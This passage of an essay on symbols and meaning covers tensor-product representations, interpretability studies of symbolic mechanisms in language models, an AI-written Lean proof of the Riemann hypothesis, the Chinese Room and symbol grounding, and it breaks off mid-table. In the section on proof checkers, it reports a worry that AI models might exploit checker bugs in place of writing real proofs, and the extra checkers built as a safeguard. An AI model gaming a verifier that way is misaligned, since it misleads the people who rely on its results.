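The example leaves out the verb, which needs a role of its own. With only two numbers per role, a third role can't be independent of the other two. If we gave the verb the role (1, 0), asking for the lover would return John plus 0.6 of "loves", since the two roles overlap by 0.6. Role vectors with three numbers solve this. In general, recovery is exact when no role vector is a combination of the others, and McCoy and colleagues note that it can still be quite accurate when this condition fails. Smolensky acknowledges that a network would need infinitely many units to handle symbol strings of unlimited length. A LISP machine's memory is also limited, but it can be expanded without changing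 the machine's program.

### Are the constituents really there?

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990. When someone writes "John loves Mary", they also write "John", so the word is physically on the page and a machine can detect it and act on it. But when the four units have activations of 3, −1, 2 and 1, John's vector (1, 2) does not occur among them. We can calculate it from them, but Fodor and McLaughlin argued that something that isn't there can't cause anything, so it would be a mystery if the network's behaviour depended on constituents it never contains.

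The four activations don't even determine what the constituents are. If the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same grid is the sum of (3, 2) in the first role and (−1, 1) in the second, and the activations give no reason to choose John and Mary over this pair.

Part of the answer is that a process can respond to constituents without extracting them first. Suppose we want to turn "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John". One fixed set of weights will do it:

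$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.96 & 0.28 \\ 0.28 & -0.96 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.6 & 1.8 \\ 2.2 & -0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each new activation is a weighted sum of two old ones, which is what units ordinarily compute. John's vector doesn't appear at any point, yet the same weights will exchange any two fillers, including ones the designer never thought of. To explain why the weights work, we have to mention the roles, because the weights turn each role vector into the other. Smolensky points out that a single step of this kind can compute many functions on strings of symbols. The weights also reduce the ambiguity about constituents. The grid can be decomposed in many ways, but these weights exchange the fillers only for some pairs of roles, such as lover and loved, and not for others, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1).

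A designed example shows that this is possible, but not that trained networks do it. McCoy and colleagues tested this more directly by editing OpenAI's GPT-OSS. To change a constituent, they subtracted the vector for one filler in its role and added the vector for another. In the sum −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the 3 with an 8 in this way should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. They also changed a filler's role while keeping the filler the same. Moving a letter from one list to another in a piece of Python code worked 95% of the time. Moving a relative clause from a sentence's object to its subject, which also required the model to change a verb from singular to plural, worked 95.8% of the time. Edits based on a rival decomposition, which respected word order but ignored sentence structure, mostly failed.

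Another of their experiments bears on Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to separate units for "John as subject" and "John as object". McCoy and colleagues fitted their formula to a network's vectors while holding back some combinations, such as every sequence of letters with C in third place, and then tested it on those combinations. If the network stored "C in third place" as an item unrelated to C anywhere else, the formula could do no better than chance. With three missing combinations, it would put the three letters in the right places only one time in six. It did far better than chance for almost all the networks, though not for arithmetic in GPT-OSS. So the vectors for the same item in different roles usually have something in common besides our labels.

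Whether this answers Fodor and McLaughlin depends on what counts as a cause. If a cause has to be a separate physical item, like a word on a page, the constituents still don't qualify. They do qualify if it is enough that changing a constituent changes the behaviour as we predicted. This second standard seems better, since science and everyday life both rely on it. Engineers, for example, treat the sideways part of a force as pushing a car off the road, even though only one total force acts on the car.

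Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that Smolensky had shown only that a network *can* be systematic. Someone could just as well wire one to represent "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John", so the theory doesn't explain why people are always systematic. This is true, but the LISP program that rejects (LOVES MARY JOHN) has the same problem. For both kinds of system, the explanation has to include where the general rules or weights come from, which for a trained network means looking at its training.

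### What trained networks do

For many years the evidence from training favoured Fodor and Pylyshyn. McCoy and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to convert English sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may form well-structured vectors only for the combinations in its training data. Their own test doesn't rule this out, because they held back combinations when fitting the formula but not when training the network.

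Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni got better results in 2023 by changing the training. Their network practised on a long series of tiny invented languages, in which some nonsense words stood for coloured dots and others for operations, such as repeating a dot three times. For each language, it saw a few examples and then had to carry out new instructions. Word meanings changed from one language to the next, so the network could not rely on memorized vocabulary and had to learn the skill of combining words. This kind of training, called *meta-learning*, produced a network that handled familiar words in new combinations much as people do. According to *Whither symbols*, which Lake co-wrote, networks trained this way match the variety of people's answers better than purely symbolic models, because people also use shortcuts that break the rules.

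Lake and Baroni designed their training to produce this skill. Large language models seem to acquire something similar from ordinary text. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examines their internal workings to find out how. The main task used patterns of random text tokens. A model might see "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", followed by "ks ixe", and have to supply the next item. Both examples follow the pattern ABA, so the answer is "ks". If they had followed ABB, the answer would have been "ixe". Because the tokens are arbitrary, knowing which ones usually occur together doesn't help. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, got 95% right after two examples.

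The attention step in each layer of a transformer consists of many separate *heads*, each of which moves different information between positions. Yang and colleagues found three kinds of head that divide up the task:

1. In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* work on the last item of each example. They find the earlier item that matches it and record that item's place in the pattern. For "iac ilege iac", the result is a vector that amounts to "A", whichever token was used.
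2. In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* look back at the ends of the examples and predict that the next item will be another "A".
3. In the late layers, *retrieval heads* look up which token is playing "A" in the unfinished example, and produce "ks".

This resembles how an ordinary program uses a variable. "A" is a pointer to content stored elsewhere, and it stays the same when that content changes.

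To test whether "A" has this function, Yang and colleagues copied activations from one prompt to another. In one example, the prompt above is paired with "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest", "ixe ks", which follows ABB but has the same answer, "ks". The examples in both prompts end with the same tokens, "iac" and "ptest", but these are the A items in the first prompt and the B items in the second. When the researchers copied the heads' activations at these positions from the second prompt into the first, the model shifted towards "ixe". The copied activations must have carried the information that the last item was a B, rather than the answer itself, because "ixe" was wrong for both original prompts.

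Other tests supported this. A decoder trained on one set of tokens to read the pattern from the heads' outputs was over 98% accurate on completely different tokens. Switching off the most important heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero. When the researchers switched off the least important heads in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all of the model's heads to have the same effect.

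Yang and colleagues examined 13 open models from four families. In three of the families, every model had all three kinds of head and was almost perfect at the task after ten examples. The fourth family, the older GPT-2, did poorly and had no clear symbol abstraction heads. The same three stages also appeared when Llama solved analogies between strings of letters and between words.

Two details count against calling this a symbol system inside the network. First, the heads' outputs keep some trace of the particular tokens, so the "A" for "iac" is not quite identical to the "A" for "ptest". Second, the heads that mattered for word analogies often differed from those for the other tasks. Llama seems to have several partly separate versions of the same machinery, whereas a LISP interpreter applies one set of machinery to every expression.

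Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* followed the three stages in three model families as the number of examples increased. The stages were already working well before the models became accurate. With one example, copying in activations from prompts with a different number of examples raised a model's accuracy from 17% to 88%. With no examples, it raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. Wessel concludes that the machinery is in the weights before the model is given any examples, and that the examples supply its input.

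The transformer's design might explain this, since attention is well suited to comparing items and looking things up. Li and Webb (2026) tested that idea in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. To measure how symbolic a network was, they used the average difference between its activations for "A" and for "B" to swap one for the other. The *flip rate* is how often the network then gave the answer that the opposite pattern requires.

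The flip rate depended mainly on how varied the training data was. It was near 0% for networks trained on 200 examples and 100% for those trained on 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, it rose from 5% with two patterns to 95% with ten. The network's design mattered much less. When Li and Webb removed several features of attention in turn, the flip rate stayed at around 90% or higher. A plain network without attention reached 100% in all five runs.

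One of Li and Webb's comparisons shows why good performance is weak evidence of symbols: two networks can do equally well on familiar material when only one has learned the pattern in a form it can apply to anything. In some of the training data, each token played only A or only B, so a network could succeed by memorizing which tokens were which. Networks trained on this data scored almost perfectly on ordinary tests, but their flip rate was near zero. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, such networks also failed when Li and Webb reversed the tokens' parts, though networks with a larger vocabulary passed this test.

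These small networks developed the symbol abstraction heads that Yang and colleagues had found, but applied the pattern by a different method, without the other two kinds of head. So a network can do the work of symbols in more than one way, even on the same simple task.

The experiments support Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation of systematicity more than their view of networks. When networks reason systematically, researchers have tended to find something like constituents inside them, and processes that respond to how those constituents are arranged. But no one had to build these in, and they are approximate. The experiments also suggest that systems become systematic because, with varied enough experience, learning the pattern works better than memorizing.

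It is less clear that this explains human cognition. *Whither symbols* gives estimates that people learn language from 10 to 100 million words, while language models train on trillions. It adds that models trained on as few words as people get are much less impressive. People may therefore start with a tendency towards symbolic structure that networks have to learn. Even so, systematic behaviour alone is no longer good evidence that a mind is a symbol system, since networks can now produce much of it.

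### Networks that write proofs and programs that check them

Approximate symbols could be a serious handicap in mathematics, where a nearly correct argument has very little value. Researchers now combine sub-symbolic and symbolic computation, using a neural network to write a proof and a symbolic program to check it.

The usual checker is Lean, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates to 2013. Lean is a programming language in which people can state theorems and prove them. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, the inference from "P and Q" to "P", takes one line:

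```
theorem first (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : P := h.left
```

This says that P and Q are propositions and that *h* is a proof of "P and Q". The part after the last colon gives the proof of P, which is the left half of *h*. Lean would reject `h.right` here because the right half of *h* proves Q. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean's users consider a proof sound only after a small component called the *kernel* has checked it. The kernel works entirely by the shapes of expressions. It is a symbolic system of the most traditional kind, and its rules are general because its designers made them general.

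Progress with this combination has been fast. Lean's own timeline records that in October 2025 a Lean proof written largely by AI settled one of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function that has deep consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

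No one could have done this by reading the proof in a day. The communities' statement relies on four checks:

- The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis says what it should. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people confirmed this on their own machines.
- The code proves that statement and not some other one. Two independent tools compared them.
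- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers that different people had written in different programming languages.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the proof has 175,187 modules and that its main theorems assume nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker took just under 28 minutes to check all of it.

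The extra checkers were there partly because of AI. Breitner writes that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people worried a model might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen any model try this without being told to, but he built a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability. It was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

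The result shows that a system whose internal workings are approximate can still produce exact work if something else catches its mistakes. A network can try a thousand wrong steps and lose only time, as long as the kernel rejects them. The kernel could have checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis years ago if given one, but it couldn't have found one. The proof that the network did find is symbolic, but that doesn't show how the network found it. Someone would have to look inside the network to learn whether it used anything like the heads that Yang and colleagues describe.

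The kernel's approval is even weaker evidence about meaning. If we replaced the name of the zeta function with G1073 throughout Mathlib and the proof, every checker would give the same result. If an error in Mathlib's definition had made the formal statement about some other function, the kernel would have accepted a proof of that too. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the work of writing the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, more than a year before there was a proof to check. Mathematicians had to judge that the statement expresses what Riemann conjectured. The kernel would also accept the same 17 million lines from any source, so its approval cannot show whether "prime number" meant anything to the network that wrote them.

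## What the symbol grounding problem asks

Few people would say that Lean's kernel understands the proofs it checks, but people disagree more about programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Searle's 1980 argument is the best-known case that neither kind of program understands, and Harnad used it as his first example of the symbol grounding problem.

### The Chinese Room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching characters across batches by their shapes and for choosing which characters to pass back. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he returns answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

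The same people also give him stories and questions in English. From outside, his English and Chinese answers look equally good, but he understands only the English ones. Since he does everything a computer running the program would do, he concludes that the program doesn't make a computer understand Chinese either. He is arguing against what he calls *strong AI*, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands, and that its program explains how people understand. He doesn't object to using computers as tools for studying the mind.

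The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists six common replies, and two of them bear directly on grounding. According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored characters, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders say that the man would now contain two subsystems, one for each language. Searle replies that the two are nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese subsystem knows only which squiggle follows which.

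In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, the philosopher Copeland agrees with Searle that the systems reply just assumes that the system understands. But he argues that Searle's inference is also invalid, because a company may have sold pyjamas to Korea even if its cleaner never has. If the man memorizes the rules, the system is inside him, but Searle's argument then needs the principle that if a person can't do something, no part of that person can. In Copeland's counterexample, kidnappers imprint a theorem-proving program on a small area of someone's brain and connect it to a screen. The victim can't follow the proofs he sees on the screen, yet part of his brain is producing them. If Searle insists that the victim can now prove theorems without realizing it, then perhaps the man who memorized the rules understands Chinese without realizing it.

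I take this to be correct as a point of logic, so the thought experiment doesn't prove its conclusion.

However, the objection gives no reason to think that the system understands, and it does not explain where the characters' meaning would come from.

Supporters of the *robot reply* try to supply a source of meaning. They would put the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it does something like seeing, walking and hammering nails. Searle points out that they thereby concede that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this and his task hasn't changed.

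Harnad (2024) argues in *Language Writ Large* that the thought experiment fails at this point. Searle can take the place of any computer because a program is the same whatever runs it, but sensing and moving depend on particular physical equipment. He can memorize the program's rules but can't take the place of a part such as a lens, so he can't become the whole robot. His failure to understand therefore shows only that one part of the robot doesn't understand.

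### The argument without the room

Searle later reduced the argument to three axioms, which Chalmers sets out:

1. Syntax is not enough for semantics.
2. Minds have semantic contents.
3. A program's syntax defines it completely.

It follows that running a program is never enough, by itself, for having a mind.

Chalmers objects to the first axiom. Whether a neuron fires depends on the signals it receives, regardless of what they are about, and its particles obey the laws of physics. If "syntax" means following rules that ignore meaning, then brains are syntactic too, yet they certainly have semantic content. He proposes the narrower principle that manipulating atomic tokens never gives those tokens meaning. This still counts against symbolic systems such as the elephant program, but not against sub-symbolic ones, where any meaning belongs to whole patterns of tokens.

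The example of the brain is a weaker objection to the first axiom than it looks. Searle accepts that people can describe a brain as running a program, but he says that it understands because of its biology. He imagines a man opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The pipes produce the right answers, but neither the man nor the pipes understand them. The first axiom requires only that following rules is not enough to give a brain contents, and on this view a brain can do both without the rules being the source of the contents.

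But Searle doesn't say which biological properties matter. Harnad (1995), in *Grounding Symbolic Capacity in Robotic Capacity*, complains that Searle advises us to study the brain but gives us no way to tell its relevant properties from irrelevant ones, such as its specific gravity.

Searle also applied the argument to neural networks, by imagining a gym full of English speakers who do the work of the units. Copeland replies that the whole gym might understand Chinese even if no individual in it does. He adds that even if the gym doesn't understand Chinese, the network it simulates still might. Searle himself often says that a simulation can lack what the real thing has, and gives the example that a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet.

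### Harnad's two dictionaries

Harnad gives the example of trying to learn Chinese using only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. You look up a word and find a string of characters you don't know, then look those up and find more unfamiliar characters. Unlike Searle's Chinese room, this example doesn't require a judgement about what the man in the room understands.

Harnad considers learning Chinese as a second language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone difficult but perhaps not hopeless, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages and secret codes. They could do so because they already had a first language and knew a good deal about the world. They counted how often words occurred and guessed what an ancient culture or an enemy government was likely to write about.

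Someone learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone has no other language to translate it into. Harnad thinks this task is impossible, and closer to the one facing a purely symbolic model of the mind than learning Chinese as a second language would be. He thinks learning a first language from the whole of Chinese literature is also impossible, a claim that language models have since made much more pressing.

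In 1995 Harnad also described the problem as a regress. The symbols in a computer mean something because a person interprets them. If that person's head contained only symbols of the same kind, someone else would have to interpret those, and so on without end. So an explanation of the interpreter's mind can't rely on another interpreter to connect symbols to their referents.

Harnad notes that, strictly speaking, the symbol grounding problem is one for people who want to explain or build minds, not for those who only want a useful machine.

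### How many words must come from elsewhere

Only some words in a dictionary need to get their meaning from outside it, because someone who already knows enough words can learn the rest from their definitions. In *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*, Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues (2008) worked out how to calculate what counts as enough. They treat a dictionary as a *directed graph*, a set of points joined by arrows. Each word is a point, with an arrow to every word it helps to define.

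Here is a dictionary of six words. For simplicity, we can ignore grammatical words such as "not", "after" and "every".

| Word | Definition | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| light | not dark | dark |
| dark | not light | light |
| day | light time | light, time |
| time | day after day | day |
| night | dark time | dark, time |
| nightly | every night | night |

The word "nightly" appears in no definition, so nobody needs it to learn any other word, and we can remove it. Now "night" doesn't help to define any remaining word, so we can remove that too. Each of the remaining four words helps to define another of the four, so we can't remove any more. Blondin Massé and colleagues call what is left the *kernel*. Anyone who knows the kernel can learn the rest of the dictionary.

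But nobody needs the whole kernel. If a person knows a set of words *U*, one round of looking things up extends it to

$$R(U) = U \cup \{v : \text{every word in the definition of } v \text{ is in } U\}$$

Suppose *U* contains "light" and "time". The first round adds "dark" and "day", the second adds "night", and the third adds "nightly". Two words are therefore enough for this dictionary.

Knowing one word would not be enough to learn the rest from the dictionary, because it contains two separate loops. "Light" and "dark" define each other, and so do "day" and "time". A person who knows no word in a loop can't learn any of its words from the dictionary, since each is defined using another word in the loop.

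Knowing at least one word from every loop is also sufficient. Suppose someone who knew these words got stuck, with some words still unknown. Every unknown word would then have another unknown word in its definition. If we traced these words from one to the next, we would eventually return to one we had already visited, because the dictionary is finite. That would be a loop in which the person knew no words, which contradicts the assumption.

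Mathematicians call a set that includes a point from every loop a *feedback vertex set*, so a smallest possible starting vocabulary is a *minimum feedback vertex set*. This dictionary has four, because each pairs either "light" or "dark" with either "day" or "time".

The calculation can be extremely slow for large graphs, and no known method is fast in every case. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues (2014) attempted it for four English dictionaries. They found exact answers for the two smaller ones. For the other two, several days of computing gave answers that were nearly the smallest possible.

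| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest starting vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 (nearly smallest) |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 (nearly smallest) |

The starting vocabulary is about 1.5% or less of each dictionary. The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries are for learners, and their editors meant to define everything with about 2,000 common words, though in principle a quarter of that number would be enough.

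These figures are rough, because Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used only the first meaning of each word and treated each definition as an unordered list of words. Somebody who knew the 373 words would also need the grammatical words, and enough grammar to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". In *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions of Abstract Meaning*, Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025) tried to separate meanings by translating eight dictionaries into a notation that numbers each word's meanings. "Admonish" meaning "warn" and "admonish" meaning "scold" become two items. But the translation lost many definitions, and they often still had to keep only a word's first meaning.

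The figures also don't show how people learn. A dictionary has a vast number of smallest starting vocabularies, all equally good. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found that people tend to learn kernel words earlier than other words, but the differences were not very large. They think it is almost certainly false that anyone learns one starting vocabulary from experience and everything else from definitions.

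The most important gap is that the calculation doesn't explain how the starting words get their meaning. Blondin Massé and colleagues assume that the reader already knows some words. They think that people learn most of these through their senses and actions, but the arrows in the graph would be the same if people were born knowing the words, or if nobody understood them. The graph also doesn't separate words that can be taught by pointing from words that can't. In the six-word dictionary, "light" and "time" are equally good starting words, although you can point to a light and it is hard to see how you would point to time.

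### Could the definitions be enough?

A defender of symbolic AI might argue that meaning doesn't have to come from outside the symbol system, because a symbol could get its meaning from its relations to all the other symbols. Chalmers considers this the most promising reply on the symbolic side, although he thinks it would require giving up the idea that single symbols carry meaning by themselves.

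The definitions in the six-word dictionary still work if "light" means *hot*, "dark" means *cold*, "day" means *summer*, "night" means *winter* and "nightly" means *every winter*. Under this reading, summer is hot time, winter is cold time, and time is summer after summer. The relations between the words therefore don't determine whether the dictionary is about days or seasons.

A real dictionary has many thousands of definitions, so a rival reading would be far harder to find and may not exist. Having only one possible reading would help a cryptologist, who already knows about days and seasons and can recognize which of them fits. It is less clear that it would give the dictionary's symbols intrinsic meaning. The disagreement is about whether a unique fit between a pattern of symbols and the world is enough for that, even if nothing in the system can use the fit.

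### Two kinds of grounding

People ask for different kinds of grounding, and Chalmers distinguishes two. *Causal grounding* connects a representation to its referent. If nearby dogs regularly activate the representation DOG, we have some reason to say that it refers to dogs. *Internal grounding* gives a representation enough internal structure to carry meaning, regardless of what happens outside the system.

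A representation can have a causal connection to what it represents without having relevant internal structure, and the reverse is also possible. An elephant detector that switches on a single LISP atom connects the atom to elephants, but the atom has no such structure. In the family-tree network, the pattern for each person reflects that person's nationality and generation, but the network has never had any causal contact with Italians.

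The distinction matters because Searle and the supporters of the robot reply are talking about different kinds of content. Searle says that if he were a brain in a vat, he could have exactly the same thoughts he has now, although most of his beliefs would be false. The content he cares about therefore doesn't depend on his surroundings, and Chalmers points out that a system lacking such content can't gain it by being connected to its surroundings. A causal connection could still help settle what a symbol refers to. Chalmers considers the two projects compatible and thinks a complete theory of meaning may need both.

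Harnad is mostly concerned with reference. In his 2024 essay, he says a word such as "cat" has a referent, but only a whole proposition, such as "the cat is on the mat", has a meaning and can be true or false. He also says that understanding a sentence *feels* like something, and that nobody knows how or why. An explanation of how "cat" comes to refer to cats might not explain that feeling.

Chalmers also accuses Harnad of confusing computational tokens with representations. Harnad uses "symbols" to mean tokens when he says that computers manipulate meaningless symbols, but to mean representations when he asks how symbols could get their meaning. Even if no token in a system has intrinsic meaning, some representation made of many tokens might. Chalmers would prefer to call the issue the "representation grounding problem".

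The charge is only partly fair. Harnad's eight criteria restrict his original argument to symbol systems, and in one like the elephant program, the tokens are the basic representations. But in 1995 Harnad extended the argument to neural networks that can only converse because, he said, a symbol system could simulate them. The confusion matters here because the symbols in such a simulation stand for activations and weights. Even if the symbols have no intrinsic meaning, we can't infer anything from that about the patterns they make up.

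Internal grounding has its own difficulty, because a representation can have a structure suitable for elephants without being about elephants. In the four-animal network, only the overlaps between patterns mattered. These overlaps are relations within the system, like the definitions in a dictionary, and a different set of things might be related in the same way.

### Why a camera is not enough

Causal grounding takes more than connecting a camera to the elephant program. When the camera is pointed at an elephant, it turns the light into a grid of numbers, which the program stores as thousands of lines such as (BRIGHTNESS 1 1 203). These lines are more tokens, which the program can compare only by shape. A person who sees them displayed as a picture will recognize an elephant, but Harnad says that the image in a camera has only derived meaning. The fact that an elephant caused the numbers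 doesn't show that the program understands them, because an elephant would also cause the marks on a photograph, which understands nothing.

The program also needs something to connect these numbers with ELEPHANT. Elephants produce very different grids depending on the distance, angle and light, and some of those grids resemble the ones large grey rocks produce. Harnad criticizes the idea that a symbol system could do all the thinking and simply have cameras attached to it. He thinks connecting symbols to the world "in the right way" is nearly the whole problem of explaining cognition.

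Neural networks now sort photographs very well, so the practical difficulty is smaller than it was in 1990. But if an engineer writes the rule or labels the training examples, the connection between ELEPHANT and elephants may come from what the engineer already means by the word. Taddeo and Floridi turned this worry into a condition that any solution must meet.

In 1995 Harnad proposed that a system should be able to tell apart, handle, sort, name and describe the things its symbols are about, all so well that nobody could distinguish its performance from a person's. He calls this the Total Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to test machines by conversation alone. A robot would need much more than a camera to pass, because it would have to recognize an elephant it had never seen before without anyone there to interpret the picture. Harnad admits that a robot might pass and still have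 no mind, and he thinks nobody could ever find out if that were the case.

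## The proposal to anchor symbols at the sub-symbolic level

A robot that passed the Total Turing Test would recognize elephants without anyone's help, but the test doesn't specify how to build such a robot. Harnad's 1990 paper sketched a design in which the system's basic symbols name kinds of things it can already pick out by perception, and the system builds all its other symbols from those names.

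### From images to names

Harnad distinguishes two abilities. *Discrimination* is judging whether two things are the same and, if not, how much they differ. *Identification* is giving a thing the right name. People can often discriminate between things they can't identify, as when someone sees that two birds differ but doesn't know what either is called.

Harnad proposes *iconic representations* to explain discrimination. A horse casts a shape on the retina, and an icon is an internal copy that preserves this shape. To compare two horses, the system lays one icon over the other and registers the mismatch. Superimposing two patterns is a mechanical process, so nobody inside the head has to look at the icons. The resemblance between an icon and a horse doesn't depend on an interpreter either. Harnad suggests measuring this resemblance by how far one could work back from the copy to the original.

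Icons of horses blend into icons of mules and donkeys, so icons alone are not enough for identification. The system therefore needs a filter that discards most of each icon and keeps only the features that distinguish members of a category from things they might be mistaken for. Harnad calls the result a *categorical representation*. He thinks some filters may be inborn but that people have to learn most of them, probably including the one for horses.

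A neural network could learn these features through supervised training on icons and their names. The features it needs depend on the examples it has been given so far. Neck length is enough to tell horses from giraffes, but not horses from mules. However, Harnad (1993), in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, calls the network a place-holder for any mechanism that can learn the right features.

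Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that such features exist. They argue that no feature available to the senses is shared by all horses. Harnad answers that people can reliably tell horses from other things by looking, so something in what reaches their eyes must make this possible. I think he is right, but his argument shows only that some calculation on the input separates horses from other things. The calculation may be far too complicated to state as a list of features.

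The filtering should also produce *categorical perception*, in which members of the same category come to seem more alike and members of different categories less alike. For example, a green and a blue are easier to tell apart than two greens that differ physically by the same amount. Harnad thinks this effect creates the sharp boundaries that names need in a world where things vary continuously.

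Once the system has a filter for horses, it can attach an arbitrary name to the category. Harnad does not think the name means anything yet. A system that produces "horse" whenever a horse is present isn't stating "This is a horse", because it has no "this" or "is" to use in other statements. The name becomes a symbol only when the system can combine it with other names.

### How "zebra" inherits its grounding

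Suppose the system has learned filters and names for horses and for stripes, but has never met a zebra. Someone now gives it a definition:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

The system can use its two filters to decide what to call a zebra:

| What it sees | "Horse" filter | "Stripes" filter | "Zebra"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown horse | on | off | no |
| Tiger | off | on | no |
| Zebra | on | on | yes |

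Harnad's system can recognize a zebra the first time it sees one. Harnad took the definition of a zebra as a striped horse from a Chinese dictionary. Someone with only the dictionary would have to look up "striped" and "horse" in turn, but Harnad's system doesn't need to, because each word has a filter that responds to things in the world.

Harnad thinks that, with a few logical words such as "not" and "all", the system could build the rest of a language in the same way. This could include words for things that nobody will ever see, such as his "peekaboo unicorn", a horned horse that vanishes without a trace whenever anyone looks at it or tries to measure it. He considers this term as well grounded as "zebra", provided that "horse", "horn", "vanish" and the other words in its definition are grounded.

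A zebra isn't strictly a horse, so the zebra definition works only if the horse filter responds to a shape that the two animals share. If the filter had learned to rely on a plain coat, it would reject zebras. The "&" also doesn't require the stripes to be on the horse, so a brown horse in front of a striped tent would turn on both filters. To exclude the tent, the system has to bind the stripes to the horse, which is the binding problem that Smolensky's tensor products were meant to solve. Harnad conceded in 1993 that the symbolic part of his model needed much more work.

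### No separate symbolic level

Harnad uses a network to connect names to their referents, because he thinks nothing in a pure symbol system does this. He uses a symbol system to combine the names in any way its rules allow, because he agrees with Fodor and Pylyshyn that a pure network cannot combine them systematically. Trained networks have since developed approximate constituents, which weakens his objection to pure networks but not his objection to pure symbol systems. A single network might be able to do both jobs.

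The hybrid's symbols are not a separate program detachable from its senses. Replacing ELEPHANT with APPLE made no difference to the elephant program, but if we exchanged "horse" and "apple" in the hybrid's definitions and left its filters alone, it would start applying "zebra" to striped apples. The names are still arbitrary, so we could correct this by exchanging them on the filters too, which would reconnect each definition to the same filters as before.

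Harnad calls this a *dedicated* symbol system. He rejects the common expectation that researchers will build reasoning from the top down and perception from the bottom up until the two meet. In his view, if the symbolic level were independent of the senses, its symbols would lose their meaning.

Harnad also claims that the shapes of icons and features help govern how the system manipulates its symbols, but the zebra example doesn't show this. The filters determine which names apply, but the "&" then combines the names by their shape alone, as a LISP rule would. In 1993 he wrote that the crucial question about his model was how grounding affects the combination of symbols, and he did not answer it. If grounding does have this effect, the system breaks his own requirement that rules apply to tokens purely by shape. He accepted that a grounded system might not be a symbol system in the formal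 sense. But in 1990 he had proposed two tests for whether a system's symbols have intrinsic meaning: whether the system meets all eight of his criteria for a symbol system, and whether it can identify and describe what its symbols refer to.

### Teaching networks about shapes and zebras

Harnad's scheme predicts that a network which has learned some names from images can learn more names from words alone and then apply them to images. Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad tested this in *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft* on ten small networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

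The training images showed circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles. Each shape appeared in eight sizes and eight positions, for a total of 256 images, though Taddeo and Floridi's review mentions nine. A network received each image through a "retina" of 49 input units in a 7-by-7 grid, where each unit responded to a small round patch of the picture. Six more input units stood for the names "circle", "ellipse", "square", "rectangle", "symmetric" and "asymmetric". All 55 inputs fed into five hidden units, which fed into 55 outputs arranged in the same way.

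The training had three stages:

1. *Sorting.* The network saw a shape and had to reproduce the largest example of it on the 49 output units for images. This took 10,000 passes through the images.
2. *Naming.* It also had to turn on the shape's name. This took 2,000 passes.
3. *Learning from words.* It saw no images. It received two names together, such as "circle" and "symmetric", and had to turn on both as outputs. This took 1,000 passes.

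During the two stages that involved names, the network also practised repeating the names.

The researchers then showed the networks the images without any names. No network had been given an image together with the word "symmetric", so it could answer correctly only by connecting what it had learned from images with what it had learned from words. The five hidden units made this possible because both images and names had to pass through them. If an image of a circle and the word "circle" produce similar hidden patterns, an output that the network has learned to turn on for the word will tend to turn on for the image too.

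The control networks skipped the second stage, so they had never learned to name the shapes they saw.

| | Full training | Controls |
|---|---|---|
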